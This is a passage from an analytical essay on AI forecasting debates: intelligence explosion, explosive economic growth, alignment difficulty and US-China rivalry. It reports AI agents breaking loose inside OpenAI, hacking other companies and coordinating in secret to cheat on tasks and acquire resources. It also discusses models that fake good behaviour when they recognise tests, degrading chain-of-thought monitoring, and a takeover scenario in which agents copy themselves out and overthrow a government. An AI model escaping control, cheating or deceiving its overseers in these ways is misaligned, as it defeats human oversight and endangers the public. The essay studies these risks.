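Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and Patel counts hundreds of other important results. Two years earlier he had asked Amodei why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. In mathematics they now do this all the time, because a computer can check the answer.

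Ord objects that proof is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. He argues that those abilities matter less in AI research, because mathematicians value a conjecture mostly for the ideas that come out of proving it, while an AI company just wants a training method that works and doesn't much care whether anyone can explain why.

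This is the best argument in the essay, but Patel's main example is less convincing. Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years before 2017, because researchers already knew its main ingredient, attention. Patel infers that a persistent AI with wide knowledge would find many such combinations. Besiroglu's warning about reasoning models applies here too. The right combination is easy to find once you know which ingredients mattered, and we can't tell from the example how many equally plausible combinations would have failed. An AI would have to use compute to test those as well.

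A conceptual breakthrough can also take a century to verify, a theme of Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Researchers can usually test ideas in machine learning faster, but a small experiment does not always predict what happens at full scale.

The researcher Cindy Wu objected more directly that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague goals into metrics a model can't game. Patel answers that good metrics already exist. Pretraining researchers can measure prediction error on text the model has not seen. They could also test how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that better learning methods tend to help everywhere. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve translation, but the transformer also turned out to be good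 at generating images.

Patel is right that some metrics are useful, but even the one he trusts most, prediction error, is an imperfect guide because it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. An automated researcher that optimised for it relentlessly could lower the error without making the model much more capable. He also says that improvements in training data have come from better filtering and better synthetic data, work that AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. His experiment with Han supports the point about filtering but didn't test synthetic data.

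A commenter called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day, because Jim did and was seeing nothing like this. Patel largely agrees with Jim's observation. He says current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't be his video editor. But his forecast only requires AI research to be one of the narrow areas in which models excel, because their discoveries there would later lead to general ability. This differs from his view in December 2025, when he thought an AI that learned worse than a child had little chance of solving the problem of learning.

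In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts much of the premise but rejects the conclusion. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together, making experiments far easier. But he does not expect the resulting models to be very different in nature.

In September, Patel had asked three researchers what technical reason would best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra suggested that models might master everything people can turn into a benchmark and still fail at other tasks, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder now at Thinking Machines, said each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after a month or so. He said that writing far more code does not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the model's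 weakest abilities hold up the work. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten asked how far the current method is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Hundreds of thousands of automated researchers won't help much if they are refining a method close to its limit.

Patel's timetable is harder to defend than his claim that AI research will speed itself up. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, and he estimates that the compute behind the leading system was growing about fourfold a year, or roughly 4,000-fold over the whole period. One more year at that rate would provide a factor of four, so better methods would have to make up the remaining factor of 1,000 and also match the gains that methods made over those six years. With r = 2 and a first doubling in six months, making up the factor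 of 1,000 would alone take 20 months. It could happen faster if r is higher or the first doubling is quicker, but the evidence from Anthropic does not establish either.

In the November debate, Erdil put the chance of an explosion within three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Their estimates differed mainly because they disagreed about this loop. Erdil told Patel that the evidence did not justify high confidence that the loop would run for many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected superintelligence that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and warns that small changes in the assumed acceleration can move such dates a lot.

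Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right about the games, AI will pass a test that Besiroglu, his former co-founder, proposed in the 2025 interview. Besiroglu told Patel that an AI finishing an arbitrary new Steam game, with no tutorials to learn from, would be a substantial reason to expect AGI sooner.

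### Could economic growth become explosive?

Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, but they expected explosive economic growth. They told Patel that growth could reach 30% a year once AI can replace workers flexibly. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

They argue that people are the input that investment can't quickly increase. Erdil gives rough elasticities of 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, so 1% more labour raises output by 0.6% and 1% more capital raises it by 0.3%. Doubling only the machines raises output by about 23%, while doubling the workforce as well raises it by about 87%. If a chip can do a worker's job, a company can buy labour as it buys machinery, and the extra output pays for more of both.

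Besiroglu tried to estimate how fast an AI workforce could grow. An Nvidia H100 chip does very roughly as much calculation per second as a human brain and costs about $30,000. If it ran software as good as the brain's, it could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so it would pay for itself within a year and the AI workforce could double about that often. The estimate is useful as an upper limit because it leaves out the cost of electricity and buildings, and wages would fall as such workers multiplied. Chipmakers would also have to double production every year, which is hard to believe for this decade given Dylan Patel's account of the lithography supply chain.

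Cowen objects that the slowest parts of the economy will hold back the rest. As AI makes some things very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and whatever AI can't do stays scarce and takes a larger share. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this happens but want estimates of which tasks resist automation, how much of output they account for, and how badly a shortage of them limits everything else. Erdil adds that workers who lose automated jobs can move into the remaining ones.

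That reply is weaker than Erdil suggests. Suppose AI takes over tasks that employ two thirds of workers, and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, output can triple. At 30% growth a year, this takes a little over four years, and then growth stops until AI can do the remaining tasks too. For explosive growth to last longer, the economy needs capable robots as well as automated office work.

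People who expect AI to spread gradually also point to earlier inventions. Erdil gave the example of Edison, who had to build power plants and run lines to houses before many people could use a light bulb. But he thinks AI could spread faster because companies already know how to take on new workers, and even a difficult job rarely takes more than six months to learn. That would require AI to be able to learn the job, an ability Patel says it lacks. Erdil considers regulation the strongest objection to explosive growth, and did not think it unreasonable to give a 10 to 20% chance that countries would coordinate well enough to prevent such growth.

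Economic growth figures are a poor early test of these forecasts. Building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth to jump only when AI can replace whole workers.

Workers' share of income might show a change earlier. In an essay at the end of 2025, Patel and the economist Phil Trammell argued that when machines can fully replace labour, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital. But a fall in workers' share could have other causes, so it would be suggestive at best.

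## How hard is alignment, and does rivalry with China rule out slowing down?

Patel recorded his interview with Yudkowsky in the spring of 2023, the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium on further AI training runs. Yudkowsky did not think that year's models were dangerous, but he thought the same methods would eventually produce far more capable systems whose goals were incompatible with human survival, and that nobody would solve this problem within a few years.

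### Would a trained system share human goals?

Yudkowsky reasons from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, and people ended up wanting things that used to go along with that, such as sex and sweet, fatty food. Once they had more options, they invented condoms and ice cream. Similarly, he expects that training an AI to get high scores will give it drives that happened to produce those scores. Once the system can get things that training never offered, he expects those drives to lead to behaviour that would no longer score well.

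Patel objected that language models learn from human text, which should give them something like a human psychology as a starting point. He also thought that being nice is simpler than pretending to be nice, so training should favour actual niceness. Yudkowsky answered that a model learns to predict everybody on the internet and has to switch quickly from one voice to another. He compared it to an actress, who doesn't become the characters she plays. He agreed that human text might make a good outcome ten times more likely, but he thought the chance was so close to zero that this hardly mattered.

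The near-zero figure is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case. The comparison with evolution is a reason to expect an AI's goals to drift, but it doesn't show that almost every drift would be fatal. As Patel told him, nobody, including Yudkowsky, knows what is going on inside these systems.

Yudkowsky made the same argument on another podcast, and Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* disputes the comparison between evolution and AI training. There was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so evolution had no chance to penalise a taste for it. AI researchers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it, and models encounter human values throughout their training. This is a good reply for any misbehaviour that developers can stage in advance. It helps less with situations that arise only once an AI could seize power, because nobody can safely put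 a model in those situations to train it.

Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, was more hopeful when he came on the show later in 2023. He put the chance of an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Those odds left time for research, including his own work on explaining why a network behaves as it does. Patel asked whether anyone would want superhuman minds enslaved forever. Christiano expected people to work out a good long-term arrangement, though slowly, and thought AI could speed this up by doing much of the thinking.

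Yudkowsky doubted that AI could be trusted with that thinking. Patel argued that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so people could let AI propose alignment methods and keep the good ones. Yudkowsky said this works when people can try an answer safely or already know what a good one looks like. If they reward proposals that look convincing, he said, the AI learns to convince them. He thought asking for a mathematical proof wouldn't help much, because deciding which theorem to prove is most of the problem.

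Patel's counterexample was Robert Oppenheimer, who built the atomic bomb as asked despite having views of his own. Yudkowsky replied that Oppenheimer never had the option of using the project to get everything he wanted, while an AI that designs its own successor might have that option.

The argument has not changed much since. In an August 2026 debate, transcribed in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence. His opponent Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed. But according to Reed (2026), Irving thinks only that the companies' plans might work, and sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI.

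### How would anyone know before handing over the research?

In September 2026, Patel put this question to Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop its reasoning models. OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem had used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens. Patel estimated that a person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to produce that many tokens. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than 3,000 working years. People can check the finished proof, but other AIs would have to monitor the work behind it, and someone would then need to know whether those AIs are reliable.

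The interview also discussed how the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, is degrading. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of cheating or deception, so they are losing some of that evidence just as they have far more agents to watch.

The interview also covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) give the chronology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name came out. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. They started hacking other companies in July, and OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of that month. In August the public learned that the incident had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Patel's essay on the incident described a series of secret AI "civilizations" that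 coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

This shows that agents can organise themselves in ways their developers did not intend, though not that the agents wanted to rule anybody. Such self-organisation is a problem for any plan that relies on inspecting one model at a time.

### One chance in three within a year

When Christiano returned to the podcast in November 2026, he told Patel that if nobody slows down, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers proceeded at full speed.

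These numbers are consistent. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving, and people then have a 50% chance of losing control of it, the overall risk is about 17%. The 50% is a reasonable figure to try because Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Combining several mediocre methods could give good odds. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works. But Christiano describes two near-term methods, closing off reward hacks (ways to earn the reward without doing the task) and building better graders. Both depend on recognising bad work, so they would tend to fail together. He expects them to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, a plan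 Yudkowsky attacked in 2023.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a scenario from the interview in which a swarm of AI agents gains effective control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies take over internet infrastructure and then overthrow the government. Häggström accepts the warning and thinks the AI companies have nothing resembling an adequate safety plan.

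Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have given much the same account in 2016, apart from the timing. The timing is the easiest part to doubt. In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says the labs' published measurements are not strong evidence of an intelligence explosion within six months. He also doubts that lab staff are seeing something specific that would justify much more alarm. He said this in September, before METR reported on Anthropic.

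Suppose Denain's doubts lower the estimate from one in three to one in twenty. With the same even chance of losing control, the risk is 2.5% in a year. That would still justify expensive precautions, though it makes an immediate halt harder to argue for. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that arguments about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion at all. The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports him, since it didn't require one.

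### Are today's well-behaved models evidence?

Most current models seem fairly nice. Patel says that how much this matters is an important crux between Kokotajlo and Erdil in their November debate. They discussed whether superintelligence would be more like humanity's descendants or like invaders, and whether AIs would become less nice as they gained power. Erdil is more hopeful about this than Kokotajlo.

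Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, sides with Kokotajlo in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), even though he thinks well of today's models. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection and what a typical person would want, he would probably pick Claude, but he remains very worried about later systems.

Good behaviour today is evidence about what training produces while people can still check most of the results. It is weaker evidence about AIs that far outnumber people and do work nobody can follow. It is also a poor test of Yudkowsky's theory, because he told Patel that the strange behaviour need not show up until the systems are smart enough to fool the people shaping them. Good behaviour before that point counts only slightly against his theory and doesn't support it.

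The evidence is also harder to interpret if a model can recognise a test, because it might behave well only when it believes it is being tested. If it nearly always believes this, researchers have very few cases that show how it behaves otherwise.

Testing models one at a time also misses what they do in groups. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. An AI company that automates its research will run thousands of agents together, so their behaviour as a group probably matters more than how each behaves alone.

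The November debate also covered whether misalignment would by itself slow the feedback loop. An automated researcher that fakes its results is useless, so a company has a commercial reason to fix the cheating before it hands over the work. That incentive should help with faults that spoil the research, but a system that does excellent research while pursuing some other aim would not slow the loop.

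### Is it too early to pause?

Erdil thinks it is. The argument quoted under the episode's title is that if a pause came now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". Patel put a similar argument to Yudkowsky in 2023. He worried that stopping before the systems were dangerous would look like crying wolf, and suggested waiting for something like GPT-6, which has since been released. People still argue for waiting.

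Yudkowsky answered that better algorithms keep making the same chips more useful, so a later pause starts closer to the danger and leaves less time. Erdil can reply that a pause needs political support to last, and that a premature one might use up that support. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on whether the public gets a clear warning before the systems become uncontrollable. In a fast takeoff, it might not.

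People also disagree about whether a pause would ever end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. KatjaGrace (2026) writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* that she sees little risk of AI staying stopped for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Her view is easier to believe, because the published methods and the chips would still exist even if a pause ruined investors.

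Because of China, Christiano wants the laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, which anyone would need to run a copy. He does not propose halting all AI development.

### China and the theft of weights

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 interview. He thought superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to reach it before China did. He wanted a long lead partly for safety, because a country two years ahead could spend several months on alignment, which would seem too risky with a lead of only two months. He also warned that the lead would be worth little while it was so easy to steal from the laboratories.

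Amodei wants to preserve the lead over China, which he describes as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, by keeping advanced chips from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, reports that Amodei restated his views on China and export controls, but that he and Patel said essentially nothing about alignment. Patel chose many of the questions, so he is partly responsible for the omission. Huang has argued publicly that export controls encourage China to build its own chips, and that America gains when the world's developers depend on American technology.

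Theft could undo much of what export controls achieve, because a thief who copies a leading model's weights doesn't need the enormous number of chips it takes to train one. The controls would still matter afterwards, because a country with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies. Research secrets may be harder to protect than weights. A company can limit how quickly anyone moves terabytes out of a data centre, but an employee can memorise a training method. Christiano therefore has good reason to concentrate on algorithmic progress, since each new discovery is another secret that could be stolen.

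Security staff at major labs have told Kokotajlo that China has probably already penetrated their systems and could take whatever it really wanted. The companies put off stronger security because it would slow them down relative to their competitors.

An American company might notice in the middle of an intelligence explosion that its models are going wrong. If China is a year behind, the company can stop for months. If China has stolen the model, the company has no lead, and stopping may hand control to someone else. Christiano therefore wants to secure the laboratories first, while stopping is still possible. On this view, the rivalry doesn't rule out slowing down, but security has to come before it. The drawback, which Aschenbrenner would notice, is that a pause uses up some of the lead.

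A treaty would avoid that drawback if both countries slowed down together. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but Patel reports that they agree America should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will need a global treaty to go well. Kokotajlo's team has published a proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A*, and in a July interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) he discusses how the two governments might agree to slow down.

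A government can prepare for both competition and agreement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND that aims to keep America's advantage while building technology to verify possible agreements. Clark also reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

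The two policies still conflict. Export controls lengthen the lead that would let one country pause without falling behind, but they also add to the hostility that makes a treaty difficult. The choice between them depends largely on how hard alignment is. If it needs six more months of work, a year's lead is enough. If Yudkowsky is right that it will take far longer than a few years, no plausible lead would be long enough, and only an agreement would help. The hawkish position is therefore most convincing to someone fairly optimistic about alignment.

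### Where Patel stands

Patel rejected the most relaxed view of alignment early on. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen published an essay arguing that AI is code that people own and control, and that the greatest risk was China winning. Patel replied within days in "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", calling it "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build. So he took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, though he also told Yudkowsky that year not to be so certain of doom.

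Patel published "Notes on China" in December 2024, after travelling in the country. In May 2025 he published "Give AIs a stake in the future", the first part of a series called "Classical Liberal AGI". He argues that AIs with something to lose under human institutions, such as property, have a reason to keep those institutions going. This is attractive because it might work even if alignment is imperfect. But it relies on AIs continuing to need human institutions, and a superintelligence might be able to set up its own.

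In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Mowshowitz linked Patel's outlook to Aschenbrenner, Cowen's circle and the founders of Mechanize, but thought Patel was realising that its predictions had not come true. In his notes to the November debate, Patel writes that civilisation needs "a plan that actually makes sense", and one chapter of the episode is titled "There is no plan, because people are in denial".
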